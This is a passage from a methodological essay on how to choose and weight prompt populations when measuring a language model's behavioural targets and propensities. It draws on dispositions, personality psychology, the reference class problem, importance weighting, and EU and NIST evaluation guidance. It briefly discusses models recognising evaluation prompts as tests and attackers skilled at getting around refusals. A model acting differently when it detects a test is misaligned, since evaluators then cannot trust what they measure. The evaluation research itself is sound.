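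But a proportion depends on how the cases are weighted. Suppose a glass breaks if it falls more than one metre, and we consider drops from any height up to two metres. If every height counts equally, the glass breaks in half the cases. If every impact speed counts equally, it breaks in only 29% of them, because speed rises with the square root of height. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this as the main objection to the account. The weights seem to depend on many things, such as how close each case is to what actually happens, and there is no obvious way to compare the sizes of infinite sets of cases. Limiting the length of prompts makes their number finite, but we would still have to decide how much each one should count.

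Manley and Wasserman reply that context sets what proportion of cases is suitable, so a thing may have to break in a higher proportion of cases to count as "fragile" in some conversations than in others. Vetter asks what the proportion should be suitable for. She estimates that a typical fragile thing breaks in at least 70% of the cases where someone drops it, but in under 1% of all situations, because it spends most of its time in a cupboard. If "suitable" can mean anything from almost none to almost all, the word conveys very little.

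Vetter's own suggestion is to drop the triggering condition, count all situations, and require the disposition to show in only a small proportion of them. This is simpler, but it works poorly for language models. The share of all replies that are fake reviews depends on both how often people ask for them and how readily the model agrees. Vetter also acknowledges a difficulty with dispositions that name a trigger, such as sneezing when near flowers, and a conditional target is a disposition of that kind.

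Some comparisons don't depend on how the prompts are weighted. If one glass breaks in every case where another does, and in some others too, it is at least as fragile under any weighting of the cases. Similarly, the conditional target fit at least as well as the two simpler ones in every case, and better in some. When each of two targets fits better in some cases, which one fits better overall still depends on the weights.

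### The same dispute about people

Psychologists have had much the same argument about whether people have stable traits. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that people's behavior in one situation is a poor guide to their behavior in another, with correlations that seldom exceed about 0.3. For example, someone who is punctual at work may always be late for dinner. Mischel therefore doubted that broad traits explain much of what people do.

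Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is as unreliable as a single exam question, and that averages over many occasions are far more stable. A standard formula shows how large the effect can be. If behaviour on any two occasions correlates at $r$, then averages over two separate sets of $n$ occasions correlate at

$$\frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

With $r = 0.2$ and $n = 20$, this is 0.83. But the formula assumes that both sets of occasions come from the same pool. A person's behavior over twenty days at the office may predict their behavior over the next twenty office days very well, but their behavior during evenings at home poorly. Adding more prompts reduces noise in the same way, but someone still has to choose the population the prompts come from.

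In 1995 Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed that what is stable in a person is often a pattern such as "if this happens, then she does that". One child may lash out when other children tease him, and another when an adult tells him off. The two could be equally aggressive on average, so the average would hide this difference. The proposal combines the profile view with the mechanism view, because it explains the pattern by a stable system of thoughts and feelings that different situations activate. In 2001 William Fleeson suggested that a trait is a whole distribution of behaviour. He found that people vary widely from hour to hour, but each person's average over many days stays much the same.

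Fleeson's averages work because each person lives one life, and next week's situations will mostly resemble last week's. A language model has no single life that determines how much each kind of situation should count in the average. It runs in many products at once, under different system messages, and a new customer can add a kind of prompt that it has never received before. A developer can also change its behaviour with a single sentence in the system message, which has no equivalent for a person. A model's overall average is therefore less informative than a person's. However, "if–then" patterns are easier to measure in a model than in a child, because a researcher can send a model exactly the same prompt a thousand times and it will have no memory of the earlier tries.

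### Measuring a propensity separately from the items

In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object that the usual scores for a model's tendencies depend on the mixture of situations in the benchmark. They try to estimate a *propensity*, or systematic tendency, as a property of the model, separate from the test items used to measure it.

They place each model at a point $\theta$ on a scale from about −3 to +3, such as extreme risk-seeking to extreme risk aversion. Each item has an interval, from $b_l$ to $b_u$, within which a model should succeed. Suppose a model has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds \$100 and the blue one \$101, even a slight preference for red leads to failure. If the blue pot holds \$200, the item tolerates a much stronger preference. The probability of success is

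$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a'(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a'(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The first $\sigma$ term falls when the model has too little of the propensity, and the second falls when it has too much. The number $a'$ sets how steep the edges are, and $A$ scales the curve so that success is certain in the middle of the interval. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make the edges steeper for narrow intervals, which keeps the probability close to 0.5 at both ends. Without an upper limit, the formula turns into the standard one for exams, in which more ability never hurts.

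The estimate of $\theta$ is the value that makes the observed successes and failures most probable. In principle, it doesn't depend on the mixture of items. Suppose a model fails every item whose interval is −3 to +1 and passes every item whose interval is −3 to +2. The model scores 10% on a test with 90 items of the first kind and 10 of the second, and 90% on a test with those numbers swapped. The estimate of $\theta$ is between 1 and 2 on both tests.

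GPT-4.1 assigned the intervals. It received a rubric describing each level of the scale, with examples, and identified the answer that an unbiased agent would choose. It then worked outwards from 0, checking at each level whether an agent with that much bias would still choose that answer. One item offers a researcher a guaranteed \$500, a guaranteed \$400, or a 75.2% chance of \$515. The gamble is worth about \$387 on average, so the \$500 is the best option. The interval is −1 to +3, so a mildly risk-seeking agent would still take the \$500 but a strongly risk-seeking one would gamble.

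Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote 1,412 such items for four scales: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and willingness to answer beyond one's knowledge. They gave the items to twelve models, both without a system prompt and with each of seven system prompts that told the model to behave at a particular level from −3 to +3. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and scale, the correlation between the instructed level and the estimate was at least 0.9. Here are some of their estimates for risk aversion.

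| Model | Told −3 | Told −2 | Told 0 | Told +2 | Told +3 | No system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | −2.13 | −2.09 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 2.31 | −0.23 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | −1.35 | 3.64 | −0.01 | 1.40 | 3.63 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.27 | −0.90 | 1.33 | 3.03 | 3.30 | −2.79 |

Ministral mostly followed its instructions. Qwen was estimated to be strongly risk-averse when the prompt asked it to strongly prefer risk. Llama 3.2, a small model from 2024, seemed far more risk-seeking with no system prompt than when told to be as risk-seeking as possible.

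Some of the failures may come from the method. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues read GPT-4o's correlation of only 0.60 on the introversion scale as resistance to the instruction. But the correlation is low because of the estimate at −3, which has a standard error of 1.96 and no explanatory power. The estimates at −2 through +3 rose in order. Nvidia's Nemotron, told to be as introverted as possible, got an estimate of +2.74, near the extraverted end. This may be because the method records only whether an answer was right, not which wrong answer the model gave, so a model that fails nearly every item could fit either end of the scale.

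### Where the choice of prompts comes back in

High correlations with the instructed level are good evidence that the scale can detect a large change, but weaker evidence that it measures a model's default behavior. The prompt for +2 on risk aversion tells the model to take the safer option unless the gamble has a massive advantage, such as more than twice the expected value. The rubric defines +2 in nearly the same way, so a model that follows the instruction will get an estimate of about +2.

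A single number also described the models' default behaviour poorly. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues report a pseudo-R², where 0 means that the fitted curve predicts no better than a simpler baseline. For risk aversion with no system prompt, it was 0.12 or lower for eleven of the twelve models. A low value is not a problem for a model close to neutral, because such a model should pass nearly every item whatever the item's interval. But GPT-4o and o1 were clearly risk-seeking, both with an estimate of −1.34, and their pseudo-R² was slightly below zero. The standard error of only 0.02 makes the estimate seem to explain more of their behaviour than it does.

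The system message is part of the prompt, so each estimate describes a model together with a system message. Leaving the message out is also a choice of prompt, so it doesn't give a neutral estimate. For Llama 3.2, the estimates with no system message and with an instruction to be neutral differed by more than 4 points.

The estimate also depends on the intervals. If the annotator had set every upper limit in the 90-and-10 example one level higher, $\theta$ would lie between 2 and 3, even with the same answers from the model. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, provides some evidence on how stable the intervals are. The team had GPT-4o write 8,376 items covering 28 propensities, each with an intended interval, and had GPT-5.1 annotate the items without seeing that interval. The two intervals matched exactly on 30.5% of the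 items, and both ends differed by at most one level on 83.2%.

The annotated and intended intervals agreed least near the middle of the scale, where an analyst would look to decide whether a model is unbiased. When the intended interval stopped at 0, so that even a mild bias should cause failure, the annotator matched it less than 9% of the time and usually extended it past 0. If the intended intervals are right, a mildly biased model that fails these items will look more biased than it is. On universalism and benevolence, the scales closest to a target of moral values, the annotated interval differed from the intended one by more than one level on average.

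The rubrics may be partly responsible. According to the one for risk aversion, a decision-maker fails a level +1 task once their bias reaches +1, but a mildly risk-averse decision-maker would still solve it. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the intervals, and they expect researchers to judge the rubrics by how well they predict behaviour.

Propensity intervals have so far improved predictions only modestly. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which questions a model would get right, using annotations of the abilities each question demands, and tested it on six existing benchmarks. When the classifier predicted results on a benchmark it hadn't trained on, adding the intervals raised its accuracy by 0.019, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When it had trained on questions from all six, there was no clear gain. The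 added information was about the questions, so this is better evidence for the annotations than for the idea that a model's $\theta$ carries over from one test to another.

Even with perfect intervals, the method assumes that a model has the same $\theta$ on every item. Suppose a model is at +2 when money is at stake and −2 when it plans a journey. It will look cautious on a test mostly about money and reckless on one mostly about journeys. The battery spreads each scale over ten contexts, such as financial advice and cybersecurity. The researchers chose these contexts because mistakes there could be serious, and in doing so they chose a prompt population. An analyst can test the assumption by estimating $\theta$ separately in each context. If the estimates agree, one number is a fair summary for those contexts. If they don't, the separate estimates are the better result, as the profile view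 would predict.

Applying the method to alignment targets raises a further problem, because each item needs a right answer. For risk, the rubric counts the option with the highest expected value as right. But the candidate targets disagree about the right answer to the manager who wants a paragraph promising to save 50% on IT costs. An analyst could build a scale that runs from putting the user's instructions first to putting other people first, but to score the items she would have to decide what a neutral assistant would write, and that decision already favours some target.

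### What evidence from inside the model would have to show

In one sense the mechanism view is obviously true, since a model's trained parameters and settings fix all its response probabilities. The dispute is over whether some part of the model represents a target and steers its replies towards it. If such a part exists, studying it could help researchers distinguish the model's target from how competently the model pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone is not enough to make this distinction.

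Suppose researchers find a pattern of internal activity that appears when the furious employee asks for a resignation letter, and they think it represents the user's welfare. They would need to show that it tracks his welfare and not his anger or the mention of rent, so it should also appear when a cheerful user is about to put all his savings into one company's shares. Strengthening the pattern should make the model more likely to bring up the rent, but should make no difference when someone wants an email to a plumber corrected. Weakening it should make the model less likely to bring up the rent. The pattern should also predict the model's replies to new conflict prompts better than patterns for rival targets do.

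The pattern would also need to have the same function under different system messages. If an instruction to please the customer only changes what the pattern responds to, the model may have one target in which the developer's wishes are a factor. If the instruction turns the pattern off and activates another, the model has at least two mechanisms, and the prompt determines which one operates. We would then still be describing a profile, though we would understand better what produces it.

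Researchers have to choose prompts at every step. To find the pattern, they compare the model's activity on prompts that involve someone's welfare and prompts that don't. If they use resignation letters for the first group and spelling corrections for the second, they may find a pattern for emotional writing instead. To check what the pattern does, they alter it and read the model's replies to more prompts. An effect on resignation letters might not appear when the model is acting as a bank's assistant. The effect may also differ between models, as it did when researchers altered models' awareness of being tested.

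Evidence about a model's internals could still justify predictions that its behaviour alone can't. An engineer who knows why glass shatters can predict the effect of a blow that nobody has tried. If researchers knew which part of a model makes it refuse to write fake reviews, they could check whether that part is also active when the request arrives through a tool. If it were, they would have some reason to expect a refusal. But the engineer can rely on the prediction because people have tested the link between structure and breaking on many kinds of glass and blows. Researchers would need to test the link between a model's internal activity and its replies on a similarly wide range of prompts.

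## What makes a reference population defensible?

Whichever of these views is right, anyone who makes a claim about a model's target has to choose prompts as evidence. A critic may object that every such choice is arbitrary. This objection is closely related to what philosophers call the *reference class problem*.

Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a sixty-year-old man is to reach eighty. He runs marathons, but he also smokes. Most marathon runners his age will reach eighty, while most smokers his age won't. He belongs to both classes and to many others, and each may give a different probability.

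Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this difficulty arises for every account of probability that gives real guidance about what to believe, not only for those that define probability as a frequency. He thinks we can dissolve the question of what the man's probability of reaching eighty really is by treating probability as conditional from the start. The probability given that the man smokes and the probability given that he runs are then different quantities that don't contradict each other. But the insurer still has to decide which of them to rely on, and Hájek concedes that this problem remains.

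A match score already has the form Hájek recommends, because the prompt population $D$ is part of the definition of $S_T(D)$. Two analysts who report 0.975 and 0.27 for the same model and target can both be right if they used different prompt populations. They still need to know which score should guide someone deciding whether to use the model.

Hans Reichenbach's 1949 advice, to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, doesn't help much here. The narrowest class is a single prompt, and an analyst can get excellent statistics on it by sampling many replies, but hardly anyone wants to make a claim about one prompt.

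Another idea is to look for a class in which the behaviour is equally likely in every part, so that no further division would matter. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, a philosophy article from 2025, points out that nobody can find or even verify such a class with finite data, because there are too many ways to divide it. It adds that statistical tools can reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, though they can't settle any individual case. Evaluators of language models are in that position. They can check a predicted rate on requests in Spanish, requests from businesses and requests late in a long conversation, and make a new stratum wherever the prediction fails. This helps them find strata, but doesn't tell them how much each stratum should count.

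### How far does the claim settle the choice?

The choice of reference population is less arbitrary once an evaluator has made a definite claim. An evaluator who makes a claim about a bank's customers can't defend a test made up of exam questions. Some claims restrict the choice more than others, as three examples show.

In the claim that a model usually serves its users' interests, "usually" refers to frequency and "users" to the people who use an actual product, so a red-team set is the wrong population. The evaluator still has to say which product and which months, and whether "usually" means most messages, most conversations or most users. In the earlier example of ten people with unwise requests, that last choice alone changed the welfare target's share from 70% to 10%.

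The claim that a model "serves your interests" is also easy to satisfy if routine requests count. The invented model from the two-target example serves users' interests on about 95% of everyday requests, such as correcting spelling, but only 5% of the time when a request would hurt the user. A customer who hears the claim may expect the model to mention the rent before writing the resignation letter. The evaluator should say whether the reference population includes routine requests.

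The claim that a model will not help with mass harm covers even a request that only one person in ten million makes, so the frequency of a request hardly matters. The relevant prompts are requests for such help from anyone who can reach the model, including people skilled at getting around refusals. But the claim would be false of nearly any model if it covered every possible prompt, so the evaluator has to specify how hard the attackers try.

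In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a European code that AI developers can sign, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask evaluators to match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model. Descriptions of attackers can be specific. For the separate purpose of protecting models from theft, the code describes one class of attackers as roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. Two reasonable evaluators could still choose different budgets, and the same model might pass under one budget and fail under the other.

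The third claim is that a model puts developer rules above instructions. This is a comparison, so the only relevant prompts are those where a rule conflicts with an instruction. The evaluator must also say whether "developer" means the company that trained the model or the company that built a product on it.

The mix of conflicts is still undecided. Suppose a bank's assistant follows its rule against revealing other customers' details in 99% of conflicts, its rule to discuss only banking in 70%, and its 50-word limit in 40%. If the three kinds of conflict are weighted equally, it follows the rules 70% of the time. If four fifths of the conflicts concern length and the rest are split evenly, it follows them 49% of the time. The claim that the model usually puts every kind of rule above instructions can be tested without weights, and it is false here because the model follows the word limit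 in only 40% of conflicts.

In all three cases, the wording of the claim is a better guide to which kinds of prompt belong in the population than to how much weight each kind should get.

### Older methods for the same problem

Psychologists and software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed *generalizability theory* for tests of people in the 1960s and 1970s. They treated a score as one of many that the tester might have obtained with other questions or markers, or on another day. Each of these sources of variation is called a *facet*. The tester has to state which facets a claim based on the score generalises over and which stay fixed.

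For a comparison of several models on dilemmas in several languages, a simplified version of their reliability coefficient is

$$\frac{V_m}{V_m + V_{ml}/n_l + V_{md}/n_d}$$

$V_m$ is the variance of the models' overall averages. $V_{ml}$ measures how much the differences between models change from one language to another, and $V_{md}$ how much they change from one dilemma to another. The test uses $n_l$ languages and $n_d$ dilemmas. A coefficient near 1 means that the differences between the models would stay much the same with a new sample of languages and dilemmas.

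Suppose the three variances are 0.010, 0.006 and 0.020. A test with 20 dilemmas in one language has a coefficient of 0.59. Using 200 dilemmas raises it only to 0.62, but using the original 20 dilemmas in five languages raises it to 0.82. If the claim concerns only the one language in the test, the language variance is part of what the tester is measuring, so it also goes in the numerator. The coefficient for the first test is then 0.94, calculated from the same data.

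Generalizability theory has begun to reach research on language models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on how large a benchmark needs to be when a language model does the scoring, cites Robert Brennan's 2001 textbook on the theory and a study that applied it to automated essay marking.

Egon Brunswik complained in the 1940s and 1950s that psychologists sampled people carefully but paid little attention to how they sampled situations. In one study, an experimenter interrupted a student at intervals during her ordinary day and asked her to judge the size of whatever she was looking at. Brunswik called this approach *representative design*. It requires the evaluator to specify an environment and sample situations from it, keeping the features of those situations in the combinations that occur naturally.

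Combinations of features matter for prompts too. A real request for fake reviews may come with an excuse, a friendly tone and three earlier refusals. A test that varies each of these separately will include mixtures that nobody sends. But if the features always occur together, an evaluator can't tell which one affects the model. *AM-Bench* could separate the effect of a threat from the effect of an opportunity only by creating scenarios with one and not the other. Deployment Simulation, OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations with a new model, is close to a representative design.

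In 1993, John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described the *operational profile*, a list of the operations a program performs and the probability of each. Musa built it up in stages, from kinds of customer to kinds of user and eventually to single operations. Testers then run each operation about as often as users will, so that the failure rate in testing predicts the rate in use. They can give extra tests to rare operations whose failure would be disastrous, because frequency is a poor guide to how much testing those operations need.

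A company could use the same approach for a bank's assistant that has no users yet. Suppose it expects 70% of messages to come from the bank's customers, 10% of those to concern loans, and 5% of the messages about loans to ask for something the bank's rules forbid. The stratum of forbidden loan requests from customers then has a weight of 0.35%. To calculate this weight, the company has to write down three estimates, which it can later compare with real records. Prompts are harder to list than the functions of a telephone exchange, though, and users will send some that the company did not list.

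### Criteria, with cases

Kaur lists three requirements for inferring a model's behaviour in use from a safety test. The test must be large enough to detect differences that matter, its inputs must represent those in use, and the model's good behaviour must extend beyond the test prompts. These requirements are hard to check directly. The seven criteria below are more practical, and real evaluations show what meeting them requires.

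The evaluator should first state the claim being made. OpenAI's test of its written rules supports the claim that GPT-5 Thinking complied on 89% of 596 particular prompts, but gives much weaker support to the claim that the model follows the rules 89% of the time. *New Report* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's summary of its publication NIST AI 800-3, similarly distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the questions in a benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the broader universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark contains only a sample of that universe, so two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

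Even generalized accuracy covers only "similar" questions. For OpenAI's prompts, those are other simple everyday scenarios, so a generalized score would account for having too few prompts but not for drawing them from the wrong population.

Both the evaluator and anyone who wants to check the result should have access to the source of prompts. Outsiders can't draw from OpenAI's logs, though they can use WildChat's older conversations. Williams and colleagues argue that sampling real use largely reduces the problem of coverage to whether the sample is large enough and whether the search for misbehaviour is sensitive enough. This advantage holds only for the traffic they sampled, which excluded the API, so it helps little with the claim about developer rules.

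The weights given to prompts should suit the claim being made. For a claim about what a model usually does, the natural choice is to weight prompts by frequency. For a claim about how much damage a model's mistakes will do, the evaluator should also weight them by their stakes. In the two-target example, the instruction target leads in everyday use, where 2.5% of requests are unwise and 0.5% are harmful. If each harmful request counts more than about 5.6 times as much as an unwise one, the welfare target leads instead. Choosing this relative weight requires comparing one restaurant's reputation with another person's rent, so the evaluator should publish the weight used.

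An evaluator can also favour prompts that distinguish well between models. Zhang and colleagues, for example, selected the requests on which their twelve models differed most. Such a set is an efficient way to find differences between models, but a percentage calculated on it doesn't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in use.

Each stratum that the claim covers should have enough conflict prompts. OpenAI's 596 prompts cover 225 clauses, which is enough to estimate the overall rate fairly precisely but too few to estimate the rate for most single clauses. A model that breaks a rule one time in five would still pass all three prompts for that rule about half the time. The number of prompts needed depends on how evenly a model's replies are divided between two targets. If 90% favour one target, ten independent prompts will usually be enough to find out which. If 60% do, it takes about a hundred,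 and if 55% do, nearly four hundred.

A model should also take the evaluation prompts for tests no more often than it does real prompts. OpenAI's traditional tests fail this criterion badly, but its simulated conversations pass, because GPT-5.2 took them for tests about as often as it did real conversations. The rate in the reference population needn't be zero, because people do paste exam questions into chatbots. An evaluator who deleted every test-like prompt would make the sample less representative.

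Evaluators should fix their choices before they see the results. Kaur notes that an observed rate of harm depends not only on the model but also on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol. An evaluator who can adjust those four afterwards has a lot of freedom to get the desired answer without changing the model.

Williams and colleagues limited this freedom by registering how they would score their forecasts for GPT-5.4. They chose to compare average scores, where each score measured how improbable a forecast made the observed counts. On average, Deployment Simulation did no better than repeating the old rates, but if they had decided afterwards to count wins instead, they could have reported a narrow success.

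Finally, the evaluator should report results by stratum so that a reader who disagrees with the weights can apply others. The spread within a stratum can also be informative. NIST describes two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about simple tables, a model tended to get consistent results when it answered the same question repeatedly, but some questions were much harder than others. Questions about logical validity were more alike in difficulty, but the models were less consistent on each one. If results on conflict prompts followed the first pattern, an analyst would have reason to look for a hidden condition in the model's target, while the second pattern would look more like random slips.

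### Oversampling conflicts

These criteria can conflict. A sample of real use looks natural and has the right proportions but contains few conflict prompts. The evaluator can get around this by sampling conflicts more heavily and then correcting the proportions, a method called *importance weighting*. The weight for each sampled prompt is its frequency in the reference population divided by its frequency in the sample:

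$$\hat S_T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{D(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, m_i$$

Here $D(x_i)$ is the prompt's share of the reference population, $q(x_i)$ is its share of the distribution the evaluator samples from, and $m_i$ is 1 if the reply matches the target and 0 otherwise. Nobody knows the frequency of every prompt, so the evaluator uses the shares of strata instead.

Suppose an evaluator tests the invented model on 1,000 prompts, of which 200 are routine, 400 are harmful and 400 are unwise. The table shows the weights that make this sample reflect everyday use, and how many replies we expect to match each target.

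| Stratum | Share of everyday use | Share of sample | Weight per prompt | Replies matching $I$ | Replies matching $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.97 | 0.2 | 4.85 | 196 | 196 |
| Harmful | 0.005 | 0.4 | 0.0125 | 40 | 360 |
| Unwise | 0.025 | 0.4 | 0.0625 | 380 | 20 |

Weighting raises the score of the instruction target $I$ from 0.616 to 0.975 and the score of the welfare target $W$ from 0.576 to 0.956. The weighted scores are the same as those in the everyday population.

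The correction makes the score less precise. Each routine reply now counts nearly five times as much as it would in an ordinary sample, so a few unusual ones can change the score. The standard error of the score for $I$ is about 0.0096, compared with 0.0049 for 1,000 prompts sampled directly from everyday use. Survey statisticians summarise this loss with Leslie Kish's *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 212, so for many purposes the 1,000 weighted prompts give only about as much precision as 212 sampled directly from everyday use.

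This design is worse for estimating how often the model matches a target, but much better for deciding which target fits best, because it measures the gap between the two targets much more precisely. Routine replies contribute nothing to the gap, and the evaluator has 800 informative prompts instead of about 30. If the shares of everyday use are known exactly, the 95% margin on the gap shrinks from about 1.1 percentage points to about 0.1.

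Weighting test prompts to match use makes the score much less reliable when the sample has very few prompts of a kind that is common in use. If a kind of prompt makes up 30% of use but only 2 of 1,000 test prompts, each of those two has a weight of 150. A different result on one of them would change the score by 15 percentage points.

If the sample omits a kind of prompt, no weight can correct for it, because $q(x)$ is zero and there are no replies to weight. Suppose a tenth of use consists of coding tasks with tools, and the test has none. If the model matches a target on 95% of the other prompts, its overall score could be anywhere from 0.855 to 0.955. The evaluator can report that range or make an assumption about the missing tasks.

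This failure is easy to overlook. The weights in a sample should average about 1, and an average well below that suggests that some kinds of prompts are missing. But analysts often divide by the sum of the weights to make the estimate more stable, which hides this warning sign. If the routine requests were missing from the invented example, dividing this way would give scores of 0.81 and 0.19. Those scores would cover only the conflicts, but an analyst might report them as scores for everyday use.

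Weights also correct only the proportions of the strata. The evaluator still has to assume that the test prompts in each stratum resemble the real ones. If a researcher writes 400 harmful requests that all sound like crime fiction, giving each a weight of 0.0125 won't make them resemble what a restaurant owner would write. Kaur compares this with medicine, where a substitute measure supports a claim about an outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the patients concerned. Blood pressure is useful evidence about strokes because it predicts them. An evaluator could sample a few dozen real requests from the stratum and check whether the model refuses them about as often as it refuses the invented ones.

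### When the weights are uncertain

Often an evaluator knows roughly how common conflicts are but not which kinds are most common. A *sensitivity report* recalculates the result across the range of weights that the evidence allows. Suppose conflicts make up 3% of use in the two-target example, and there are between 0.5 and 5 unwise requests for every harmful one. If $r$ is that ratio, the gap between the two targets is

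$$S_I - S_W = 0.03 \times \frac{0.90r - 0.80}{1 + r}$$

The table also includes the conditional target $C$, which is to follow instructions unless that would harm third parties.

| Unwise requests per harmful one | $S_I - S_W$ | $S_C - S_I$ | $S_C - S_W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.007 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.023 |

The gap between $I$ and $W$ ranges from −0.007 to 0.019, so the evidence doesn't establish that either fits better. An evaluator who reported only the last row would have concluded that the model follows instructions. But $C$ fits better than both throughout, as it does under any weights that include both kinds of conflict.

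A random sample of real use could settle whether $I$ or $W$ leads. The lead switches when 47% of conflicts are unwise, or 8 unwise requests for every 9 harmful ones. If the evaluator found 100 conflict prompts in the sample and 70 were unwise, a margin of error of 9 points would put the unwise share between 61% and 79%, or about 1.6 to 3.8 unwise requests for every harmful one. $I$ would lead $W$ throughout that range. If conflicts make up 3% of use, finding 100 of them means sorting through about 3,300 prompts, which is tedious but feasible for a company with its own records.

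Choosing the range of weights also takes judgement. The range in the earlier calculation kept the ratio at or above 1, so $I$ led throughout. An evaluator should justify the range, as they would a single set of weights, by explaining why ratios outside it are implausible. A complete report would also allow for error in the stratum scores, which come from a limited number of prompts and an imperfect judge.

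### What official guidance asks for

NIST has begun to ask for some of these declarations. The draft guidelines in its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) place defining an evaluation's objectives and selecting benchmarks before running the tests and analysing the results. In its work on statistical models, NIST also urges evaluators to use an explicit model for their analysis and disclose its assumptions. One family of models it suggests can estimate generalized accuracy more precisely than a simple average, but relies on more assumptions about the data.

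The European code gives more detail about conditions of use. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool that 13 independent experts developed to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to models that pose systemic risks, such as help with large cyberattacks or the loss of human control, so a tendency to write fake reviews would normally fall outside it.

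According to Samwald and colleagues, signatories' evaluations must have *external validity*, meaning that the results represent the model's behaviour outside the test. Signatories can support this by documenting how varied the test environment is and how it differs from the real context. Evaluators must also match the expected context of use, for example by giving the model the same tools. Signatories report to the EU's AI Office how people have used the model and how they expect people to use it, along with their uncertainties and assumptions about that use.

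The code treats misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values as separate *propensities*, or tendencies of a model. Signatories must also specify the principles the model should follow, how it should rank principles and instructions, and which topics it should refuse. This means they must describe one of the candidate targets, the developer's written rules, in some detail. But the code's appendix on evaluations doesn't require them to state how much weight each kind of prompt carries, so two companies could follow the code and still report averages over very different mixtures of prompts.

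The code's rules on elicitation also combine two populations that support different claims. Evaluators have to match the skills of likely misusers and the ordinary context of use, and also draw out the full range of behaviour that a model is likely to be capable of. Drawing out the full range is sensible for finding out whether a model can help with a weapon. For a propensity, it measures how far someone can push the model towards a behaviour, which may be very different from how often the model behaves that way without being pushed.

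Signatories must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These let the AI Office see what the prompts look like, but they reveal little about rare kinds of prompt. If conflicts make up 3% of an evaluation, five random samples have only a 14% chance of including one. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and drawing them separately from each kind of prompt would be more useful for checking a claim about the model's target.
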